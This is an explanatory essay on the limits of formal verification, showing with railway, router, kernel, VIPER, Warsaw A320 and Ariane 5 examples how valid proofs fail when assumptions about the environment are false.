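# When verified systems fail because their model of the environment was wrong

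## What a proof about a machine covers and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a design or program meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and Internet routers. Its main attraction over testing is coverage. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) explains that a proof of correctness holds for all inputs, while tests try only some.

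A proof about a machine is a proof about a description of the machine and its environment. Software that controls a railway crossing gate works only if certain assumptions about trains, sensors and motors are true, and people have to supply those assumptions before the proving starts. If one of them is false, a train can reach an open gate even though the proof is correct. Some researchers now propose to guarantee the safety of advanced AI with proofs based on a mathematical description of the world, so past errors in such descriptions now matter to more people.

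A *requirement* is a condition people want to hold in the world, such as "the gate is down when a train passes". A *specification* states precisely what the system must do, and the proof is about that statement. The *environment model* is the set of assumptions about everything outside the system, including physics, sensors, operators, attackers, network and hardware. *Verification* establishes that the system meets the specification. *Validation* checks that the specification and the environment model fit the world and the users' needs. Proof alone cannot do this, because people must also examine the actual railway. *Certification* is an authority's confirmation that a system met a standard. It usually rests on process, testing and review, and need not include any proof.

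Every proof also leaves part of the machine itself unproved. The *trusted computing base* is the set of unproved parts (compiler, operating system, hardware, connecting code) that must work for the proof to apply. The *verification boundary* separates the code that proofs cover from the code that people trust without them.

### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how these pieces fit together in the 1990s. Their paper *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the computer controlling the turnstile cannot detect that a visitor has entered. It has signals only for a coin, a push on the barrier, a lock and an unlock. The software can therefore enforce the zoo's requirement only by relying on two assumptions about the barrier: visitors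 must push it before they can enter, and it does not move when locked. Seeing a visitor push through before the first unlock signal would disprove the second assumption, whatever the software was doing.

The general scheme is

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the domain assumptions (what the environment does regardless of the machine), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, where the letter for W is E, is strict about this: the deduction must need "no further knowledge of the environment". Every fact about the world that the argument uses therefore belongs in W. When something in W is false, the deduction is as valid as it ever was, but it no longer gives any reason to believe R.

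Jackson doubted that W, the description of the environment, could ever be complete. Engineers design computers to behave like formal systems, but they don't design roads or runways that way, and any general statement about a road or runway may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Looking back on her work with Jackson, Zave wrote of the environment's place in requirements that "it is the only thing". Philosophers and computer scientists have also long disagreed about whether proof can apply to physical machines at all.

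W also contains different kinds of statement. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates domain properties, which follow from natural law, from domain hypotheses, which happen to hold (for example, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and from expectations about what people will do. Suppose the designers of an automatic handbrake want it to release when the driver wants to start. They reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, that pressing the accelerator raises the engine speed, and that the software should therefore release the brake when engine speed rises. Each step of the derivation is in order, but the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the software may release the brake before the driver wants to start.

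### A level crossing

Take a railway crossing with a sensor on the track 1,000 m before the road.

- W: every train passes the sensor on its way to the road; no train exceeds 45 m/s (162 km/h) on that stretch; the gate is fully down 20 s after the signal to lower it.
- S: the controller sends that signal the moment the sensor fires, and keeps the gate down until the train has gone.
- R: the gate is down when a train passes.

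The proof is one line of arithmetic. A train travelling at 45 m/s or less takes at least 1,000/45, or about 22.2 s, to arrive, and the gate needs 20 s, which leaves at least 2.2 s to spare.

Now a train comes through at 55 m/s. It arrives after 18.2 s, 1.8 s before the gate finishes closing. The controller did exactly what S required, and rerunning the proof checker would find no error. This can happen without any change to the crossing if the railway buys faster trains.

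A train at 47 m/s also breaks the assumption, but it takes 21.3 s to arrive, and the gate is down by then. The true limit for this crossing is 50 m/s, so trains could run between 45 and 50 m/s for years without an accident, and that clean record would not be evidence for W.

A proof still applies if its model allows for more than actually happens. For example, a proof that assumes trains travel at 45 m/s or less holds even if no train ever exceeds 30 m/s. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) gives the general condition that a proof about a model applies to the deployed system only if the model includes everything the system can do. Whether it does is an empirical question that further mathematics cannot settle.

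*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear experimental example of valid proofs from false assumptions. Its AI system plays an unfamiliar puzzle game, infers the rules, and then proves theorems about those rules in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The researchers set the action budget on two levels just too low to win and ran the system three times on each. All six runs produced a machine-checked proof that the level was unwinnable. The proofs also stated the smallest budget that would allow a win, and two of them got it wrong, giving 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. In the first case, the system had missed that a block growing onto fuel collects it. In the second, it had attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was the cause.

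The verdict "unwinnable" happened to be right in both runs, as the 47 m/s train happens to be safe. With one more unit of budget, the first level would have been winnable, but the same faulty rules would still have supported a proof that it wasn't. After the researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win was possible, it found the faulty rules, and its new proofs gave the correct costs, apart from a one-unit difference in how it counted the winning move. The researchers could check these results because they had searched the game program exhaustively, which nobody can do for a railway.

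### What an assumption list looks like

Careful verification teams publish W, or as much of it as they can identify. In *Protocols to Code* (2024), Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues verified a router for SCION, a redesigned Internet architecture that Swiss banks use for clearing payments. They proved that packets travel only along authorised paths, never loop, and never take certain routes that cost a network money without earning any. They also proved that the router's roughly 4,700 lines of code follow the protocol and do not crash. In the process, they found critical bugs that extensive earlier review and testing had missed. Their proofs rest on the following assumptions.

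| What the SCION proof takes for granted | Where the assumption sits |
|---|---|
| The network and attacker models cover everything real networks and attackers do | Environment model |
| Cryptography is perfect: attackers can exploit flaws in how the protocol uses it, but cannot break it | Environment model |
| The control plane, the separate service that finds and authorises paths, is correct and secure | Environment model |
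| The compiler, runtime system, operating system and hardware work correctly | Trusted computing base |
| External libraries behave as the team described them | Trusted computing base |
| A few unproved lemmas relating raw bytes to abstract packets are true | Proof |
| The two verification tools are sound | Proof tools |
| One manual translation of the specification, from one tool's notation to the other's, is faithful | Proof tools |

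The attacker in this model is strong and can eavesdrop or inject packets anywhere and use the secret keys of networks already under hostile control. The proof does not cover a real attacker who can do anything else, just as the train proof does not cover a train moving at 55 m/s.

Haque, D'Souza and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel*, did something similar for Muen, a very small operating system that keeps the programs on one computer isolated from each other. They divide their assumptions into implicit ones and explicit ones, which are specific enough to dispute. They explicitly assume that the clock counters on all processors agree when scheduling begins and that an illegal instruction halts the whole system. They also assume that the 64-bit counter never overflows, which would take about 195 years at three billion ticks a second, and that no time slice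 exceeds 2³² ticks, because the timer field is 32 bits wide. They write that if any of these assumptions fails, the proof "will not go through" and counterexamples exist.

The proof implicitly assumes that the processor's address translation and virtualisation instructions behave as the team modelled them. This is by far the largest assumption, and it is harder to test than the width of a counter.

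Some of a proof's assumptions can be tested. Muen generates a tailored system for each configuration, and the general proof holds only if the generated memory tables meet certain conditions. Haque and colleagues wrote a tool that tests those conditions in about six seconds per configuration. It flagged undeclared memory sharing in three configurations built with one version of Muen. The tool can test the tables because they are files on a disk, but no comparable check exists for the processor.

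Hardware is part of the trusted computing base for SCION but something to model for Muen. Jackson had already noticed that the boundary between the machine and its environment depends on the job, since for people writing an operating-system kernel, the rest of the same computer is the environment.

### Other ways verified software goes wrong

Verified software can fail because its specification is wrong, even when the environment model is right. If S required the crossing's controller to lower the gate only after the last carriage had cleared the sensor, a proof could show that the controller does exactly that. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a real case in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. One decompression step has to divide by 2^d and round to the nearest whole number, which means adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The mathematical specification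 added the constant 1,664 instead, so it defined the wrong function.

The fault can also lie in code that no proof covered. At the crossing, for example, the proved controller might send its signal through an unproved driver that loses it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer writing as kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs and finding a memory error in the runtime system underneath.

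The remaining possibility is a faulty proof checker. Proof assistants such as Lean confine the final check to a small program, the kernel, so people need to trust only a little code. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel certify a proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and says such bugs are rare but do exist. Hillel Wayne, in his newsletter Computer Things, also considers a broken prover far rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong.

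That is probably still true, though evidence against it emerged in 2026. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account, which traces the discovery to an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* lists three more soundness problems that AI testing exposed in Lean, including one that an OpenAI agent turned into two separate exploits.

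A patient enough reader could find all of these faults in the text. But reading alone can't show whether the level crossing's assumption that "no train exceeds 45 m/s" is false, because that depends on how fast the trains actually go.

### Sorting the cases

When a verified system fails, it helps to know which assumption was false, such as one about physics, what a pilot would do, or what an attacker could reach. It also matters whether anyone had written the assumption down, because an operator can then check it when conditions change, for example when faster trains are introduced. Even the people who made an unwritten assumption may not notice it, since a model with no variable for rain cannot represent the assumption that the track is dry. Fisher (2023), in *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, gives several reasons why environment models are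 too simple. Engineers trim them to fit their tools, make generous assumptions by accident, or simplify on purpose because nobody can describe the whole environment.

Assurance also varies in strength, and accounts of famous failures are often imprecise about this. The strongest kind is a machine-checked proof about the design or the code. A proof on paper or a model-checked design is weaker but still mathematical. Model checking means that a program has searched every reachable state of a simplified model. Certification without proof is weaker still.

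Many of the famous cases belong in that last class. When an airliner ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its braking software had worked according to its specification, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* recounts, but the software meeting its specification is not the same as having a proof. Full proofs have taken too much work for most systems. By 2014, the specifications and proofs for one operating-system kernel came to 480,000 lines, according to Ringer and colleagues. The failure of a certified system is evidence about how competent engineers come to hold false beliefs about things like runways, not evidence that machine-checked proofs break. A proof built on the same false belief would have passed the checker.

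## The argument that no proof reaches the physical world

Programmers have been proving things about programs almost since the first ones were written. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. Twenty years later, some computer scientists expected a great deal from such proofs. Tony Hoare, whose rules for reasoning about programs became standard, wrote that people could in principle deduce from a program's text "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment". Once they had proved the program, compiler and hardware correct, they could predict the results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Both quotations appear at the top of the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the dispute that followed.

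Hoare allowed for faulty electronics but not for a false assumption about the world outside the computer. Three papers from 1979 to 1988 attacked hopes like his. People still cite them together, although the papers make quite different arguments.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. Colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. This process exposes errors, sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs and found no error in either. Opinion shifted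 only when a third group's proof agreed with the American result.

The three authors thought nobody would ever do this for a program. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification made up entirely of trivial steps, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail" because nobody could come to trust it.

Proof checkers have largely answered this part of the argument. A user of a machine-checked proof has to read the theorem and its assumptions, but can leave the 20,000 lines to the checker. W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification in Washington, compared this to compilers at the time, since nobody reads the machine code they produce either. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. The SCION router is one of several counterexamples.

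Two other points in the paper have lasted better. The first is that people's requirements for a program are informal while the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other without a proof. The second is what De Millo and colleagues call the Titanic effect. Designers who believe a structure is provably right tend to strip out its redundancy, so when it does fail, it fails badly. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling exceptions, reasoning that run-time errors "should not occur in verified programs". If De Millo and colleagues were right, proving a system correct could make it more dangerous. Their evidence came from a language manual, though, and they cited no system that had failed this way.

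*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979) contained eleven letters, nine of which supported the paper they discussed. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, wrote that his worst errors had been in programs that met their specifications, but the specifications themselves were wrong. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 17% of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 60% on enhancements, documentation and efficiency.

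Maurer conceded that Hill's kind of error could happen, since there is "no way of proving what users want", but he still defended verification. He expected a verified program to go wrong like a workforce working to rule. For example, it might post a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified otherwise. Leslie Lamport, who also defended verification, compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. Looking back on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but thought they had set up a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and its most naive believers. He admitted that there had been quite a few such believers.

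### Smith on the model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command had the warning checked, which took 15 to 20 minutes. It was false, because the radar had picked up echoes from the moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether a proof would have helped. He was writing for a congress of physicians on accidental nuclear war. Some of the systems then under discussion would have left launch decisions to computers, which would have had only seconds to decide, too little time for an air marshal to intervene.

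1. Programmers write a program in terms of a model of the world, and every usable model leaves out most of the world.
2. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, which people also write in terms of a model.
3. The running program acts on the world itself, including the parts that the model leaves out.
4. No mathematical theory tells anyone how well the model fits the world.
5. Therefore a proof of correctness does not establish that the program will do what people intend.

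The conclusion follows, as the false alarm caused by the moon shows. Suppose the specification had required an alarm whenever the radar received strong echoes from above the horizon. Even with a valid proof that the program met this specification, the moon would still have set off the alarm. A specification that accounted for the moon would have prevented the false alarm, but the credit would belong to whoever thought of the moon, not to the proof.

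Premise 4 is true, but engineers can still check a model without a theorem about how well it fits. They can measure the speed of trains, or point a radar at the sky for a month and look at what it detects. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, responded to Smith by pointing to a large compendium of computer failures. Some had mundane causes such as carelessness, while others were subtle ones "that only experience alerted us to". So people do sometimes repair their models, usually after a surprise. That is tolerable for a payroll program, but for a launch system it is tolerable only if somebody has time to notice the surprise, and the proposals that worried Smith would have removed that time.

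### Fetzer on programs and machines

Smith was mainly concerned with the world around the computer. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, Duluth, thought the trouble started inside it. In *Program verification: the very idea* (1988), he argued that the phrase "program verification" mixes up two kinds of thing. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Deduction can establish conclusively what is true of logical structures, and an algorithm is one.
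2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical, causal system.
3. People can learn how a causal system behaves only from experience.
4. Experience can support a claim about future behaviour but never establish it conclusively.
5. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer put the conclusion strongly. Verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

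Slides by Harrison (2008) show four boxes in a column: the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof connects only the middle two. Fetzer's objection concerns the step between the design model and the actual system, while the informal step that De Millo and colleagues describe is between the requirements and the specification. None of the boxes represents things outside the system, such as the moon.

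Ten researchers answered Fetzer in a letter published under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* in Communications of the ACM in March 1989. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had attacked a goal nobody held and ignored existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. The signatories included Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, who already knew that hardware could fail because they had both made their names studying how computer systems fail.

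Fetzer called his critics "The Gang of Ten" and conceded little except that a sentence about assembly language "may be literally false". He answered their main charge by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive, from relative verification, which is not. Only the relative kind applies to causal systems, such as a verified operating system running on a computer. He said Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had wanted the absolute kind. This is only partly fair to Hoare, who wrote of mathematical certainty but made an exception for the electronics.

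Thirty years later, Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including real ones that run on hardware, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the bare claim that nobody can verify a program, but not the argument above, because a specification that every program meets does not constrain what any machine will do. Fetzer himself insisted in an online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

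Despite the insults, the two sides agreed on the logic but disagreed about whether anyone had ever thought otherwise and what the point implied for research.

### Is all engineering like this?

The ten researchers also accused Fetzer of misunderstanding the role of mathematics in engineering generally. If his argument counts against verified software, it counts equally against bridge design. A structural engineer's calculation covers an idealised beam, and real steel may contain a crack, but nobody concludes that engineers should stop calculating.

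Maurer had made the same comparison ten years earlier. He blamed the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on engineers who gave no thought to proving that their bridges would stand. De Millo and colleagues rightly called this "a complete distortion of fact". The designers had calculated the effect of the wind, but they modeled it as a steady sideways push and left out the twisting that wind can set off in a light, flexible deck. The collapse therefore supports Smith's argument better than Maurer's.

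The comparison with engineering shows that proofs about software have no special defect, but not that the assumptions behind a given proof are as good as those behind a bridge. De Millo and colleagues observed that people trust the classical stress equations because they see bridges that stand. An environment model written last year for a new controller has no such history.

They also argued that engineers can live with approximation because small errors in a bridge have small effects, whereas changing one bit can wreck a program. This difference is real, but it matters less for physical assumptions. The level crossing in the previous section had 2.2 seconds to spare, so a train slightly over the assumed speed limit did no harm. Designers can add a margin like that only to quantities they have thought of, so a margin on missile speed would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the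 moon.

John Rushby, a verification researcher at SRI International, wrote *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (1993) for the officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration who approve aircraft systems. The report has sections on the benefits and the fallibilities of formal methods, and it does not offer proof as a substitute for the rest of certification. It distinguishes a specification's internal consistency, which tools can help check, from its fidelity to the outside world. Rushby advised certifiers and applicants to agree on how they would validate a formal specification before relying on it.

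He also explained why proof looks attractive for aircraft software. A failure that could destroy an aircraft should have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. The figure assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing cannot confirm such a number, since 10⁹ hours is a hundred times what the whole fleet will fly. Regulators therefore apply the figure to aircraft systems and assign no numerical reliability to the software inside them. Another difficulty is that software does not wear out at random but fails because of mistakes in specification, design or construction.

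A proof seems to fill the hole, but it can't supply the number either. Suppose a valid proof shows that a system never fails while its assumptions hold, counting the trusted computing base among the assumptions. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false).

To claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the applicant must show that the environment model is equally reliable, and no one can measure its reliability to nine decimal places. With the proof, the applicant no longer has to worry about the program's logic, but still has to worry about the sensors, the pilots and the weather.

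### VIPER

The marketing of a British microprocessor suggests that some people did need Fetzer's warning, though the ten letter-writers thought nobody did. VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, came from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the Ministry of Defence. Its designers intended it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it halt whenever it detected an error. According to its promotional material, it was the first microprocessor on sale with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

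Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the machine-checked part of that proof under contract. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) describes exactly what it covered and remains one of the clearest accounts anyone has given of their own proof's limits. Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), an outside review commissioned by NASA, reached similar conclusions. The design existed as a series of descriptions, each more detailed than the last, and a full proof would have connected them all.

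| Connection | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set to "major state" model (the phases of each instruction) | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof in six months, with over a million inference steps | Arithmetic, which both descriptions represent by the same unexamined expression |
| Instruction set to "block" model (registers, decoder, arithmetic unit) | Cohn deduced what each instruction does in the block model | Proof that these results match the instruction set |
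| Block model to logic gates | RSRE compared them by simulation, using more than 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns cover every case, and a check of the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, which RSRE tested in 4-bit slices |
| Logic gates to physical chip | Manufacturers made chips and RSRE tested them | Proof is not possible here |

VIPER's specification described how the chip processes instructions but not what happens when an operator resets it or when memory fails to respond in time. No proof against that specification could show that VIPER handles either event safely, although both are important in a safety-critical processor.

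Cohn also found mistakes in the models. One description had the processor check for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. An RSRE designer had already proved that description correct by hand, so the hand proof was wrong too. Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when she translated a diagram into logic. She deduced plausible results from the faulty version before noticing the mistake by unsystematic inspection.

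None of the errors in the original models turned up in the chips, because manufacturing was under way before Cohn started and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. A correct model would therefore not have guaranteed a correct chip either. Cohn concluded more generally that people cannot prove things about a designer's intention or a piece of silicon.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". In the foreword to their report, John Kershaw, who led the project, named Fetzer and accepted his point that, in strict mathematical terms, nobody can claim a proof of any physical device. This was the easier point to concede. The advertisements would have been wrong even if every chip had matched its circuit diagram, because the proof from instruction set to gates was unfinished, and finishing it was ordinary, if tedious, mathematics. VIPER is therefore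 better evidence of how advertising can overstate a careful result than of the gap Fetzer described between proofs and physical devices. Neither Cohn nor Brock and Hunt reported a design fault in a manufactured chip.

Charter Technologies, a small British company that marketed VIPER products and had printed the claim of proof in its own literature in 1987, sued the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation over the slogan. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" means. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, had predicted with two colleagues in 1987 that computer proofs would lead to litigation of this kind. He wrote about the affair in *The fangs of the VIPER* (*Nature*, 1991) and later in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of computer proof.

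MacKenzie treats the dispute as a clash between two respectable meanings of "proof". Cohn, Brock and Hunt took a proof to be a complete chain of formal steps. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics is unproved by this standard, and said the social processes that satisfy mathematicians were good enough for him. He was defending a wider use of the word by appealing to the same social processes that De Millo and colleagues had used to argue against verification. A buyer could accept either meaning but would need to know which one the seller intended.

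### How often the gap matters

Smith and Fetzer were right that a gap always exists. Their arguments are valid, and no better theorem prover will close it. But they apply equally to a pocket calculator and a missile-warning system, so they can't tell anyone which of the two to worry about. If a proof rules out harm while its assumptions hold, then

P(harm) = P(an assumption is false) × P(harm, given that it is false).

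The philosophical arguments show that nobody can prove the first factor is zero, but they don't estimate its size or address the second factor. A false assumption may have no effect, as with the 47 m/s train, or it may cause a false alarm that somebody catches in 15 minutes.

Cohn guessed that the kind of correctness she had proved was still "a relatively minor contribution" to the reliability of real systems, compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts, though she said she was no expert on reliability. Better estimates need counts, such as MacKenzie's later tally of computer-related deaths. For aviation, Rushby quotes a count of 163 accidents that destroyed large aircraft between 1982 and 1991. Investigators officially identified the cause of 120 and attributed 15 of those to a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. This count does not separate broken parts from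 false assumptions, which would require a closer look at individual accidents.

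## Accident reports: wrong assumptions about physics and sensors

Accident investigators can look more closely because they have flight recorders, wreckage and access to the manufacturers. They traced three well-known failures to false assumptions about physical quantities or sensors. These failures happened at Warsaw in 1993, in French Guiana in 1996 and off Western Australia in 2008. A fourth investigation, into a JetBlue flight in October 2025, was still open in August 2026.

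No public record shows a formal proof for any of the four systems. Aviation authorities certified the three Airbus aircraft, and the Ariane 5 project qualified its rocket through tests and reviews. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, pointed out that the aviation software standard of the time required no particular mathematical verification and accepted practical demonstration instead. The Airbus A330's engineers came closest to formal methods by writing its flight-control requirements in a formal language, but they then relied on reviews, simulation and testing.

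### Lufthansa 2904, Warsaw, 1993

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers send engine exhaust forwards. Both help an aircraft stop on a runway but could cause a crash if deployed in flight, so the computers on an Airbus A320 allow them to deploy only after landing. The computers can't detect a landing directly, so they infer it from sensors in the landing gear.

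Polish investigators described this logic in their 1994 report, which Peter Ladkin later annotated in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. With the flaps fully extended, the spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes could not operate until the aircraft's weight had compressed both main landing-gear legs. The wheel brakes also required the wheels to be turning at the equivalent of 72 knots (133 km/h). The designers had assumed that an aircraft on a runway rests firmly on both legs and that its wheels turn at close to the aircraft's speed.

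On 14 September 1993, a storm front was crossing Warsaw airport as Lufthansa flight 2904 approached from Frankfurt. Controllers warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose lift. The pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the manual recommended, and banked the aircraft slightly to the right against a crosswind.

The right leg touched the runway 770 m from its start, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h). The wings were still producing a lot of lift, and the left leg touched down nine seconds and 755 m later. The pilot flying tried the brakes right after the first contact and, when nothing happened, asked the other pilot to help.

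The spoilers and reversers began to work when the left landing gear touched down, but the wheel brakes started working about four seconds later. Up to several millimetres of water lay on the runway, three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, and the aircraft aquaplaned. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 m further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and the other 68 people on board survived.

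The investigators also criticised the pilots, who had switched off the weather radar and overlooked a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the aircraft's limit. The pilots had not considered whether the runway was long enough for their extra speed, and they tried to brake when they could have taken off again. The investigators calculated that an aircraft at that ground speed, on that much water, required more runway than Warsaw had, so the nine-second delay in braking may have mattered less. But required landing distances normally include a safety margin, so prompt braking might still have stopped the aircraft.

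A rough calculation from the recorded figures suggests that the aircraft would barely have stopped on the runway even if it had begun braking at first contact. After the left leg touched, it slowed from 154 to 72 knots over the remaining 1,275 m, an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². The distance needed to stop from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a. The aircraft was moving at 170 knots at first contact, so it would have needed about 1,990 m of the 2,030 m that remained. If it had touched the same spot 20 knots slower and braked at once, it would have needed about 1,550 m.

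The extra speed also contributed to the delay. Aerospatiale, one of the companies behind Airbus, calculated that the wings were producing too much lift to let both legs compress until the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. The investigators would have expected an aircraft of that weight to touch down near 130 knots. The computers' test for a landing therefore suited normal landing speeds, but the manual told crews to fly faster than normal when they expected windshear. Comparing the braking logic with the windshear advice might have revealed this conflict before the accident.

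In 1995, Ladkin applied formal methods to the flight crew manual's description of the braking system rather than to its code. He treated the manual as a high-level specification and translated its English into diagrams of states (such as "spoilers retracted") and the actions that change them. The diagrams have an exact meaning in a logic that Leslie Lamport devised for reasoning about change, so software can check them. Ladkin thought the manual needed this because ordinary "and" and "or" cannot express how conditions change over time.

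The manual's rules for spoilers and reversers show why precision would help a pilot. The spoiler rule mentions "MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear), while the reverser rule mentions a signal that the main gear is compressed. A pilot who has just felt the right wheels hit the runway could reasonably believe that the gear has touched down. The Polish investigators thought the bounce on the right leg had misled the Warsaw crew in this way. A precise specification could list exactly which signals the computers need, but pilots could not learn from it that one leg might stay uncompressed for nine seconds, because that depends on speed, wind and the angle of the wings.

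Ladkin also noted that engineers calculated the A320's stopping distance from the wheel brakes and anti-skid system alone. At Warsaw, these were the last devices to start working, about 13 seconds after the aircraft first touched the runway. Later A320 software opens the spoilers partway when only one landing gear leg has compressed and the pilots have selected reverse thrust. This reduces lift, which helps the other leg compress.

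### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute later. An inquiry chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 had two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Before a launch, an alignment function works out which way the unit is pointing. Its results are meaningless after liftoff, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at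 least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The alignment function computed a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Any larger value caused an exception, an error that interrupts the program.

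The engineers had examined every operation that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk. Because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80%, they protected only four. They decided that the other three, including the horizontal bias, had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

The assumptions were right for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

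| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias grows too large for the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket starts to break up and destroys itself |

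The overflow would not have destroyed the rocket without a second false assumption. The designers expected exceptions to come from random hardware failures, which rarely strike two units at once, so they specified that a unit should shut down after any exception and let the other take over. But both units ran the same program, so a software error could disable both. After the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore off its boosters.

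Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 that had not been adapted to the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Furniss, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that the inertial system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. Those flights provided good evidence that the horizontal bias stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but none about Ariane 5.

Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the source code contained no explanation of the decision. The inquiry concluded that the large volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's requirements, so the supplier had no specified trajectory to check the software against.

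A proof could have helped here, even with the wrong data. To prove that the conversion never overflows, an engineer has to supply an upper limit for the horizontal bias. An engineer with only Ariane 4 data would have supplied an Ariane 4 limit, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof. But the limit would then have been in the list of assumptions, where other people could have calculated, without a flight, whether Ariane 5's planned trajectory would exceed it.

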